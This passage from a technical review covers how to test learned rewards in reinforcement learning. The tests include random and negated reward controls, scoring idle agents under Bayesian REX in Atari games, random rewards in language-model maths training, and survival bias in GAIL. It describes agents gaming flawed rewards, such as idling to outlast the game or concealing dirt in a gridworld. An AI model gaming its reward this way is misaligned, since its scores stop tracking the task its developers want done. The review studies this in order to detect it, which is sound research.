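$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\big)}$$

Each $J$ is a true return, and $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible one. With 100 as that estimate, ATAC's scores give 100 / 8.5, or about 12, for hopper-medium and 100 / 51.9, or about 1.9, for hopper-medium-replay. The replay data come from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in more ways, not all of them good. A wider range of data can therefore make an agent more dependent on a correct reward. Half Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, which removes the link between length and quality, and there the wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

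This measure and the degradation percentage serve different purposes. Li and colleagues take the worst of the wrong rewards because they want to know how safe it is to get the reward wrong. Someone evaluating a learned reward should take the best of them, as Shin and colleagues do, because the learned reward has to beat that score.

The wrong-reward agents also had some help from the true reward, because Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and picked whichever scored best under the true reward. Deleting the falls also added knowledge of the task, although ATAC's results with the true reward were similar with and without them. The experiments show that a good policy can be found without an informative reward in the data, but a user without the true reward would have to guess the right amount of pessimism.

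### Datasets that do need a reward

Some later work on preference learning checks its datasets before using them. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets for Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They recorded everything an agent did while learning a task, until it succeeded about half the time. To check the datasets, they trained IQL on the true reward and on zero, random and negated rewards. The table shows those success rates beside the results of two reward-learning methods given 500 comparisons: the standard Bradley-Terry approach and their own method, LiRE, which sorts clips into ranked lists.

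| Task (success, %) | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Standard learned reward | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 |
| Press button behind wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Close box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

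All five tasks pass the check, since the true reward beats the wrong ones by at least 54 points. On the first three, the standard learned reward did no better than an all-zero reward. Without the control, a reader might take 24.8% on the sweeping task as partial success. Too little training partly explains the failure. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward network for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, the success rates on those three tasks rose to 33%, 25% and 36%.

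Li and colleagues had also used Meta-World, where ATAC trained on wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning. They recorded their data from a competent scripted controller with added noise and ended each episode when the arm reached its goal. They note that the original environment does not signal the end of an episode at the goal and that its data generally lack the bias. Choi and colleagues ran their check only with IQL, not ATAC, so a more pessimistic algorithm could still do well on their datasets without a good reward.

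Other researchers now choose datasets with this problem in mind. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' data because agents cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) runs its main tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses D4RL's halfcheetah-random dataset, which earlier work found particularly hard for preference learning.

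Not every paper follows this practice. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) still uses D4RL recordings of Hopper and Walker, including hopper-medium-replay, which is easier to defend than hopper-medium. With IQL, the replay dataset clearly passes the control, scoring 61.0 with the true reward and at best 16.5 with a wrong one. AWR, however, scored higher on it with the average reward than with the true one. Because the outcome varies by dataset and algorithm, a verdict on D4RL as a whole can't establish whether a particular result depended on the reward.

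### Random rewards in language-model training

The same control gave a surprising result for language models in 2025. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward is a program rather than a learned function, but it can be replaced in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such programs, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which correct rewards raised a model's accuracy by 29.1 percentage points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points.

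Oertell, Zhan and colleagues objected that random rewards should not change performance at all. Training follows the policy gradient, the direction of change that most increases the expected reward. If the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ does not depend on what the answer is, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

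The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual updates are noisy, but the accuracy curve averaged over many runs should be flat.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Two algorithms that follow the policy gradient closely, RLOO and REBEL, left its accuracy unchanged under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms that add practical shortcuts, changed its accuracy considerably under random rewards. With GRPO, accuracy rose in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random seed.

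One of the shortcuts is clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. With a limit of 20%, there is no incentive to raise a probability of 0.1 above 0.12, but a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping can therefore hold back unlikely answers more than likely ones, even when the rewards are noise. Consistent with this, Oertell and colleagues found that in a task with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

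A drift towards likely answers would raise accuracy only if those answers were often right, and researchers disagree about why they would be. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard problem set, but had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. It attributes the Qwen model's gain to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. It also found that the official chat format sharply reduced the Qwen model's initial accuracy, so part of a gain measured from that low start could be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

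*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested the memorisation explanation by giving the model only part of each problem. After training on spurious rewards, the model got better at completing the MATH-500 problems it had newly learned to solve, but not at completing problems from LiveMathBench, which shows no signs of contamination. Qwen3-8B behaved like the older Qwen model, while Llama and OLMo models showed no memorisation effect. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly, but the same problems improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which suggests the model had learned to format its answers better.

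*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on the algorithm, arguing that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The paper also compares its training problems with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math and finds no overlap. This addresses a concern about the training problems, but the evidence of memorisation is about the test problems, so both accounts could be partly right.

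Gupta and Joshi bring in evidence from partly random rewards. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A coin-toss reward has $\rho^+ = \rho^- = 0.5$, so $J = 0$ and theory predicts that the policy will drift without learning. In one reviewed experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. When half were reversed, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Because the effect of a bad reward varies this much between models and even between seeds, a random-reward control is informative only if it uses the same model, algorithm and prompt as the main experiment and covers several seeds.

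## Scoring untrained agents with the learned reward

To test how incompetent behaviour scores under a learned reward, researchers freeze the reward, run agents of known quality, and add up the reward each one receives. This can expose a fault before an agent trained on the reward learns to exploit it. Retraining an agent on a trivial reward is a separate test, which shows whether the task needs a learned reward.

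### The procedure

The reference policies should range from no skill to expert play and include both a random and a no-op policy. Copies of an agent saved at different stages of training, called checkpoints, can provide intermediate skill levels. Researchers run each policy for many episodes and record its average learned return, true return, episode length and learned reward per step. Where no true reward exists, people can rank the policies instead.

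The random policy sometimes needs adjusting because its actions tend to cancel each other out. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robot arms. They repeated each random action several times so that the arm covered more of the space.

The next step is to compare the order of the policies under the two rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it in this form:

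$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs tied only under the learned reward, and $Y$ counts those tied only in the reference ranking. Full agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives –1. The learned reward in the three-square task scores –1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this measure to the rollout method described earlier, partly because training agents is resource-intensive in the environments it considers.

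Scoring just two policies can reveal a flawed reward before any agent is trained. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a hand-written reward rather than a learned one. It compares a scripted policy that carries dirt to the bin with one that conceals any dirt it stands on. Over 20 random layouts, the concealing policy averaged 24.0 under the flawed reward and the carrying policy averaged 23.9, but their true scores were 0.0 and 3.6. Every episode lasted 40 steps, so episode length cannot explain the result.

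### Many rewards that fit the same data

A single learned reward gives each policy one return, with no indication of how strongly the data support that return. Brown and colleagues, who found the idle Beam Rider agent described earlier, used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which produces thousands of rewards consistent with the same data.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues supplied 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by game score, which gives 66 pairs. They masked the score on the screen. A network then learned to summarise four consecutive frames as 64 features, written $\phi(s)$. Its training tasks included reconstructing the frames, working out which action the player had taken and predicting which recording ranked higher. They then froze this network and defined the reward as a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, so only the weights $w$ remained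 to be learned.

Many sets of weights fit 66 comparisons. Bayesian inference assigns each set a probability, called its posterior probability, that depends on how well it explains the rankings:

$$P(w \mid \text{rankings}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i \prec j} \frac{e^{w^\top \Phi_j}}{e^{w^\top \Phi_i} + e^{w^\top \Phi_j}}$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the features over recording $i$, and the product covers every pair in which recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$. Each factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed preference. The prior $P(w)$ excludes weights that give the worst recording a negative return. Because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, Brown and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1.

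They drew samples from this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change to them. It accepts every change that improves the fit and some that worsen it, so it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods needed more than ten hours for one sample because they had to train an agent to evaluate each candidate reward.

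Scoring a policy is also fast, because the same episodes can be reused for every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. The policy's return under a sampled reward with weights $w$ is then $w^\top \Phi_\pi$. The mean of these returns across the sampled rewards is the policy's predicted return. The 0.05 value-at-risk is their 5th percentile, so the policy gets at least that return under 95% of the sampled rewards. This percentile is a reliable lower bound only if the features capture what matters in the game, the sampler has run long enough and the rankings are accurate.

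### Beam Rider, worked through

Policies A to D are checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score of Beam Rider, a shooting game, taken after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates.

| Policy | True score | Episode length | Predicted return | 0.05 value-at-risk | Predicted return per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 0.0125 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 0.0161 |
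| C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 0.0190 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.0194 |
| No-op | 0.0 | 99,994.0 | 102.5 | –1,557.1 | 0.0010 |

The predicted returns put A to D in the right order, so their TAC is 1. Adding the no-op policy creates four more pairs, all in the wrong order, so the TAC falls to (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2.

The no-op agent earns about 0.001 per step, one nineteenth of policy D's 0.019. It gets the higher total because it survives until the emulator times out, almost 34 times as long as D. To find the constant $c$ that would equalise the totals if subtracted from every step, set

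$$102.5 - 99{,}994\,c = 57.6 - 2{,}965\,c$$

which gives $c \approx 0.00046$, about 2% of what policy D earns per step. Subtracting 0.00087 would bring the no-op agent down to policy A's level. The reward does rate idle frames well below competent play, but a tiny error in its level is enough to reverse the ranking of the totals.

Scoring only a random policy would probably have missed this. Brown and colleagues did not score one, but policy A, which had only 25 training updates, ranks last of the four checkpoints. Random play is also very unlikely to last 99,994 steps when policy D lasts fewer than 3,000. A random agent would therefore probably have earned a low return, and the reward would have appeared to pass.

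The value-at-risk does put the no-op policy last. Its value of –1,557.1 is only about –0.016 per step, so some sampled rewards give an idle frame a small positive reward and others a small negative one. If the returns under the sampled rewards follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 46% of those rewards give the idle agent a negative total. Its predicted return of 102.5 is an average in which large positive and negative totals mostly cancel out.

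### A low bound on good play

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, but the no-op agent never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues also scored a policy trained on the most probable reward in the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. They then added two recordings to the original 12, one of the MAP policy ranked above them and one of the no-op policy ranked below them, and ran the inference again.

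| Policy | True score | Episode length | Predicted return before | Value-at-risk before | Predicted return after | Value-at-risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 202.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849.3 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,020.8 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 8,780.0 | 98.2 | –370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
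| No-op | 0.0 | 7,000.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | –5.0 | –13.5 |

Before the additions, the MAP policy played best, scoring 401 points, but its value-at-risk bound was –370.2, far below the idle agent's 1.0. Anyone choosing a policy by that bound would have rejected it. Brown and colleagues suggest that the bound was low because of the recordings. The best recording scored only 32, so none showed an agent reaching the top rows of bricks, and the rankings did not rule out that only the lower rows should be hit. A low bound can therefore result from unfamiliar behaviour as well as bad behaviour.

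The bound didn't rank the no-op policy last, because policy A's bound was 0.5. Over all six policies, the TAC is 0.47 for the predicted return and only 0.20 for the bound. The average per step has a higher TAC, 0.73, and correctly ranks the no-op policy last. However, it ranks the MAP policy below C and D, even though the MAP policy's true score is more than nine times either of theirs.

After the new recordings were added, both the predicted returns and the bounds ranked all six policies correctly. But those recordings came from the two policies that had caused the trouble, so this is no longer an independent test. A fairer test would use a policy that wastes time in a different way, such as moving the paddle from side to side without releasing the ball.

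The no-op agent's total also depends on when the experimenter stops the game. If every idle frame earns about the same, running it for 99,994 steps instead of 7,000 would raise its predicted return from 41.2 to about 590. Brown and Niekum (2019) ran it that long in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier version of the work, and got a predicted return of 6,256.2 and a bound of –134.9. Their method used different features and scaled the weights differently, so the time limit cannot explain the whole difference between 41.2 and 6,256.2. Researchers should report the time limit with any no-op score.

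### When every sampled reward is wrong

The other three games show how much a no-op policy's usefulness depends on the rules. The returns below are predicted, with the value-at-risk in brackets.

| Game | Policy D | No-op | Policy D per step | No-op per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 (31.5) | 102.5 (–1,557.1) | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | 13.9 (6.2) | 41.2 (1.0) | 0.014 | 0.006 |
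| Seaquest | 55.8 (25.3) | 2,471.6 (842.5) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Enduro | 526.2 (192.9) | 245.9 (–31.7) | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 (63.8) | 18.8 (3.8) | 0.177 | 0.037 |

In Space Invaders, aliens shoot the idle agent after 504 steps, sooner than they shoot any of the checkpoints. In Enduro, a racing game, the idle car creeps along the track and the episode lasts 3,322 steps, the same as for policies A and B. Idling doesn't prolong the episode in either game, and the idle agent's predicted return is already the lowest.

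Seaquest, a submarine game, is the clear failure. The no-op agent scored no points in 99,994 steps, yet its bound is 33 times policy D's. Value-at-risk can detect a problem only where the sampled rewards differ, and nearly all of them give idle frames a positive reward. Subtracting a small constant from every step would not fix this reward, because equalising the totals would take about 0.0247 per step, which would wipe out policy D's entire return. In Beam Rider, the equivalent correction removed about 2% of D's return.

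Adding one 3,000-step recording of the idle agent, ranked last, lowered the agent's predicted return in Seaquest to –321.7 and its bound to –578.2. The fix slightly changed the rest of the ranking. Policy D fell to 3.2, below policy B's 3.7, although D's true score is higher (887.6 against 827.2).

In three of the five games, the predicted return ranked the no-op policy above all four checkpoints. The value-at-risk corrected this ranking fully in Beam Rider, partly in Breakout and not at all in Seaquest.

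Long episodes explain only some of these errors. Brown and colleagues also compared three Beam Rider agents over the same length of play, the first 2,000 steps. One agent had learned to dodge between two of the enemies' firing lanes without playing properly. It scored 2.2 points, and the learned reward correctly ranked it last, with a predicted return of 28.8. But the learned reward ranked the other two in the wrong order. An agent trained with Bayesian REX had a predicted return of 68.1, nearly twice the 36.7 of an agent trained on the true score, though it earned less than a third as many points.

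People can also supply reference policies that no training run would produce. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately poor ways, such as hiding behind a shelter or firing to miss. Over full games, hiding scored no points but earned a predicted return of 83.0, while shooting only some columns of aliens scored 315 points and earned 56.2. Over the first 600 steps, hiding earned slightly less than shooting some columns, 32.4 against 34.6. Over those same steps, firing to miss earned 30.0, or 63% of the 47.8 for good play, so most of the learned return came from behaviour that the two had in common.

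### Other ways to measure the spread

Training several reward networks from different random starting points gives an ensemble, whose disagreement is easier to compute than a full posterior. For $K$ members, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for language-model rewards, uses the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

This number can be large even when two members agree on every preference, because comparisons do not fix the level of a reward, and one member may give 10 points more to everything. To reduce this effect, Brown and colleagues subtracted policy A's return under each member before comparing policies. That removes a constant added to each episode, but a constant added to each step cancels only if the episodes are the same length.

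A learned reward can pass the no-op test and still misrank agents that play the game. In Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed the test, an ensemble of five networks scored the no-op policy at –19,817.9, far below the other policies. But the ensemble also scored policy D at –386.3, below policy A's 0, although D's true score is almost three times A's.

They also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen weights to produce many variants of one network. Over 50 variants, the idle agent's value-at-risk in Breakout was 3,912.4, compared with 28.5 for policy D. In Enduro, it was 849.8, compared with 422.3 for D. Since D's episodes were longer, the dropout reward per step must have been higher for idling than for competent driving.

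A small spread across an ensemble is also weak evidence that a reward is right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment with language-model rewards by Gleave and Irving, in which the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They attributed this partly to all the members starting from the same language model, which makes them likely to share its mistakes.

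### Recent comparisons of learned and true rewards

Recent papers use parts of this procedure, though often without an idle agent. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the TAC of five reward-learning methods on three simulated robots. The results range from –0.01 to 0.88, and no method is best on all three. The comparison uses trajectories from training runs, so it covers only the kinds of behaviour agents produced while learning. Such a sample can leave out a lot, as the perfect ranking of Beam Rider's four checkpoints shows.

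Krack and colleagues tested the learned reward on ten random and ten expert trajectories for each robot task. They used Kendall's tau, the rank correlation on which the TAC is based, to measure how closely the learned reward's ranking of the moments within each trajectory matched the true reward's. The match was much worse on the random trajectories, although the model had trained on both kinds. The true reward varies little when a robot achieves almost nothing, which makes the ranking harder to predict. This weakness matters because an agent learning from scratch begins with this sort of behaviour.

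The average tau was 0.82 on tasks in the training data but 0.47 on closing a drawer, which was not in the training data. On expert trajectories alone, it fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Krack and colleagues trace the drop to random trajectories on which the true reward is almost always zero while the learned reward keeps changing. Part of the disagreement may come from the true reward, which is mostly all-or-nothing for this task. Researchers also still need to compare whole episodes, because tau compares the order of moments within a trajectory and cannot show whether an idle robot would earn a higher total than an expert.

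An untrained baseline can also replace the reward instead of the agent. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) compares robot reward models with a control that reads only elapsed time. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading robot reward models all overrated behaviour that people would penalise, such as unsafe movements and superficial shortcuts. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the training data brought the scores closer to human judgements, much as one idle recording did in Seaquest. Developers who add such data need to keep some kinds of bad behaviour out of training, so that they can still test the reward on behaviour it hasn't seen.

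## Checking episode length and the sign of the reward

The idle Beam Rider agent earned the highest learned return because its episode was so long. A return is a sum, so a reward that is always positive favours long episodes and a reward that is always negative favours short ones. If every step earns the same reward $r$, an episode of $T$ steps has the return

$$G = r\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

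The fraction grows with $T$ whatever the agent does. A positive $r$ therefore pushes the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias), while a negative $r$ pushes it to end the episode (termination bias).

Both biases depend on the reward the agent receives after the episode ends. Formally, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and most algorithms assign that state a reward of zero. Ending the episode therefore means giving up further reward if rewards are positive, and avoiding further penalties if they are negative. This is harmless when the sign comes from the task, as with a bonus for every step that a walking robot stays upright. But the sign of a learned reward often comes from a formula the researcher chose before collecting any data.

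A quick check is to rescore the recorded episodes with a constant reward of the same sign as the learned reward. If the ranking of the policies stays the same, that ranking is no evidence that the learned reward measures anything except episode length. In Beam Rider, ranking the four checkpoints and the no-op policy by episode length gives the same order as ranking them by predicted return.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

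Adversarial imitation algorithms must convert the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward. Kostrikov and colleagues compare three common formulas. The original GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Some later versions use $\log D$, which is never positive. AIRL's training reward is the sum of the two and can take either sign.

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
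| 0.1 | 0.105 | –2.303 | –2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | –0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | –0.105 | 2.197 |

The rewards $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$ and their sum all rise with $D$, so they rank single steps the same way, but they can rank whole episodes differently. Suppose a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Under $\log D$, a random hopper that falls after 20 steps gets a total of about –14, while an expert that stays up for 1,000 steps gets about –693, so the untrained agent scores higher. Under $-\log(1-D)$ the totals are 14 and 693, and the expert scores higher. Under the sum, both get zero. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ changes the $\log D$ totals to –12.6 and –69.3, which narrows the gap but keeps the order.

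Even a good discriminator can rank the random hopper above the expert. If $D$ is 0.1 on the random hopper's steps and 0.9 on the expert's, the undiscounted totals under $\log D$ are $-46$ and $-105$. The discriminator would have to output more than about 0.955 on the expert's steps to rank the expert first.

### A loop that earns more than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues use the three-square task to show how $-\log(1-D)$ fails when the agent should finish quickly. The expert goes straight to the goal, while a second agent steps back to the start once before it finishes. Let $r_1$ be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and $r_2$ the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0 for it and its reward is also 0. The two returns are

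$$G_{\text{expert}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2, \qquad G_{\text{loop}} = r_1 + \gamma^2 r_1 + \gamma^3 r_2$$

The expert's return is higher only if

$$r_1 < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_2$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 0.0199 / 0.99, or about 0.02, so the first move must earn less than about 2% of what the last move earns.

An ideal discriminator outputs the expert's frequency for a move divided by the sum of both agents' frequencies. The first move makes up half of each agent's moves, so $D = 0.5$ and $r_1 = 0.693$. The last move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so $D = 2/3$ and $r_2 = 1.099$. The first reward is 63% of the second, and the looping agent earns 2.44 while the expert earns 1.78. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The ratio is the same in any base, so the conclusion does not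 change.)

With these rewards, the inequality holds only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73. A reward ten steps away would then count for about 4% of its value, which is too little for most long tasks. Training the discriminator further hardly helps either. If the agent loops $n$ times, $r_1$ stays at 0.693 and $r_2$ rises to $\log(n+2)$, so the agent would need to loop about $10^{15}$ times before going straight to the goal gave a higher return.

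This seems to contradict the theory behind GAIL, in which training makes the agent's behaviour match the expert's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out that the mathematical results for these rewards assume all episodes have the same length. That assumption fails in tasks where the agent can end the episode.

### Good scores without demonstrations

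Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do from the sign of the reward alone by freezing a GAIL discriminator before any training. The discriminator output 0.5 for every input, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ was 0.693 at every step. The Hopper agent mentioned earlier learned from this reward without demonstrations, and its true return was around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. The standard Hopper task gives 1 point per step for staying upright and adds the robot's forward speed. A robot that merely stood up for 1,000 steps would also score about 1,000, so survival bias is enough to explain the result.

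The agent also outscored behavioural cloning, which did use demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings to make imitation harder. They note that cloning trained on the full recordings is competitive with GAIL.

With the same formula, $-\log(1-D)$, and no special treatment of episode endings, an agent controlling a simulated Kuka robot arm completely failed to imitate human demonstrations. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block as fast as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and controller.

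A negative reward can help in tasks like these. Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, trained a discriminator on the agent's own behaviour, without demonstrations. The reward was $\log D$, which was negative whatever the agent did. Agents that saw only images still learned several maze tasks quickly, while a version of GAIL with access to demonstrations failed. Dsouza suggests that trying to match the demonstrations interfered with the useful incentive to finish early. The experiments used only three random seeds, and several truly constant rewards did not work, for reasons Dsouza could not establish.

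The trick also failed in a gridworld with a strip of lava, where both the lava and the goal end the episode. A negative reward encourages the agent to reach whichever is closer, and a positive reward encourages it to avoid both. The right sign alone is therefore not enough to solve this task, which makes it a better test of a learned reward than an ordinary maze.

### A pair of mirror-image tests

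Researchers can detect either bias by running the same algorithm on two tasks that need rewards of opposite sign. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes such a pair, built from the three-square layout. The agent can move back and forth between the first two squares for up to 10 moves, or leave through the third. EarlyTerm+ gives 1 point per move, so the best policy is to stay. EarlyTerm– takes away 1 point per move, so the best policy is to leave at once.

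The table gives the returns of three fixed policies, counting one reward per move, with the normalised scores in brackets.

| Policy | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm– |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 (1) | –10 (–3.27) |
| Always leave | 2 (–0.31) | –2 (1) |
| Random | 3.875 (0) | –3.875 (0) |

An algorithm whose reward has a fixed sign, regardless of the demonstrations, gets a perfect score on one task and does worse than random on the other. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds on demonstrations from an optimal agent. Two GAIL implementations, one from the imitation library and one from Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm–. A third GAIL implementation did the reverse. The demonstrations show the correct move from the middle square in both tasks, so missing information doesn't explain the failures.

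Comparing these programs on only one of the tasks would have been misleading. On Hopper, for example, a program with survival bias has an advantage unrelated to how well it imitates. Orsini and colleagues found this pattern in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes ended early when a robot fell or dropped a pen. On those tasks, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards as long as the absorbing state had an implicit reward of zero.

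Preference learning has a related weakness. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares clips of equal length and ignores whether a clip led to an early ending. In EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm–, all clips of the same length have the same true total reward, so the comparisons contain no information. The reward network stayed close to its random initial values, and performance ranged from random to expert depending on the seed.

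### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, replaces the implicit zero with a learned reward. Whenever an episode ends, in the demonstrations or in the agent's own experience, the algorithm adds a transition into an absorbing state and another from that state to itself. An extra number in each observation is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and the rest of the absorbing observation is all zeros. The discriminator trains on these transitions too, so it can learn whether the expert's episodes tend to end. If the absorbing state earns $r_a$ per step, an episode of $T$ steps has the return

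$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{T}\,\frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

This corrects both of the earlier rankings. The expert hopper never falls, so the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data and $D$ should be low there, say 0.1, compared with 0.5 everywhere else. With $\log D$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the hopper that falls after 20 steps gets a return of $-201$, while one that stays up gets $-69$. In the three-square task, both agents end up in the absorbing state, so $D$ is about 0.5 there and $-\log(1-D)$ gives them 0.693 per step from then on. The expert gets there two steps earlier and finishes with 69.7, ahead of the looping agent's 69.0.

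Experiments support the correction. Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned the Kuka tasks from the same kind of demonstrations. When Orsini and colleagues added the absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ lost its large advantage on tasks with early endings. The AIRL reward then did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, with $\log D$ only slightly behind. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, $-\log(1-D)$ did better.

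Some methods that learn no separate reward network need the same correction. Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn) learns a Q-function, which estimates the return after each action, and derives the reward from it. It assumes the absorbing state is worth zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) replaces that zero with $r_a/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_a$ is a fixed maximum reward in the expert's data and a fixed minimum in the learner's. If those rewards are $1$ and $-1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the absorbing state in the learner's data is worth $-100$ instead of $0$.

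They tested the change on a task in which a moving point had to reach the centre of an area without entering a red zone that ended the episode. IQ-Learn did not reach the centre consistently, while the corrected version solved the task. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried the same closed formula with their learned reward and found it much less stable, possibly because their $r_a$ changed throughout training and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula multiplies every change by 100. *RAPID* (2025), a system for flying drones at high speed from camera images, uses LS-IQ, including its handling of absorbing states.

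The correction has drawbacks. Adding an extra number to a list of joint angles is easy, but Dsouza notes that the correction may be harder to implement or train with images. The absorbing state is also the same however the episode ends. In the lava task, suppose $D$ is 0 on the step into the lava and 0.5 everywhere else, including the absorbing state. Under $-\log(1-D)$, an agent that walks into the lava misses one reward of 0.693 out of a total of about 69, or 1%. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) also argues that existing GAIL rewards fail in tasks with several terminal states.

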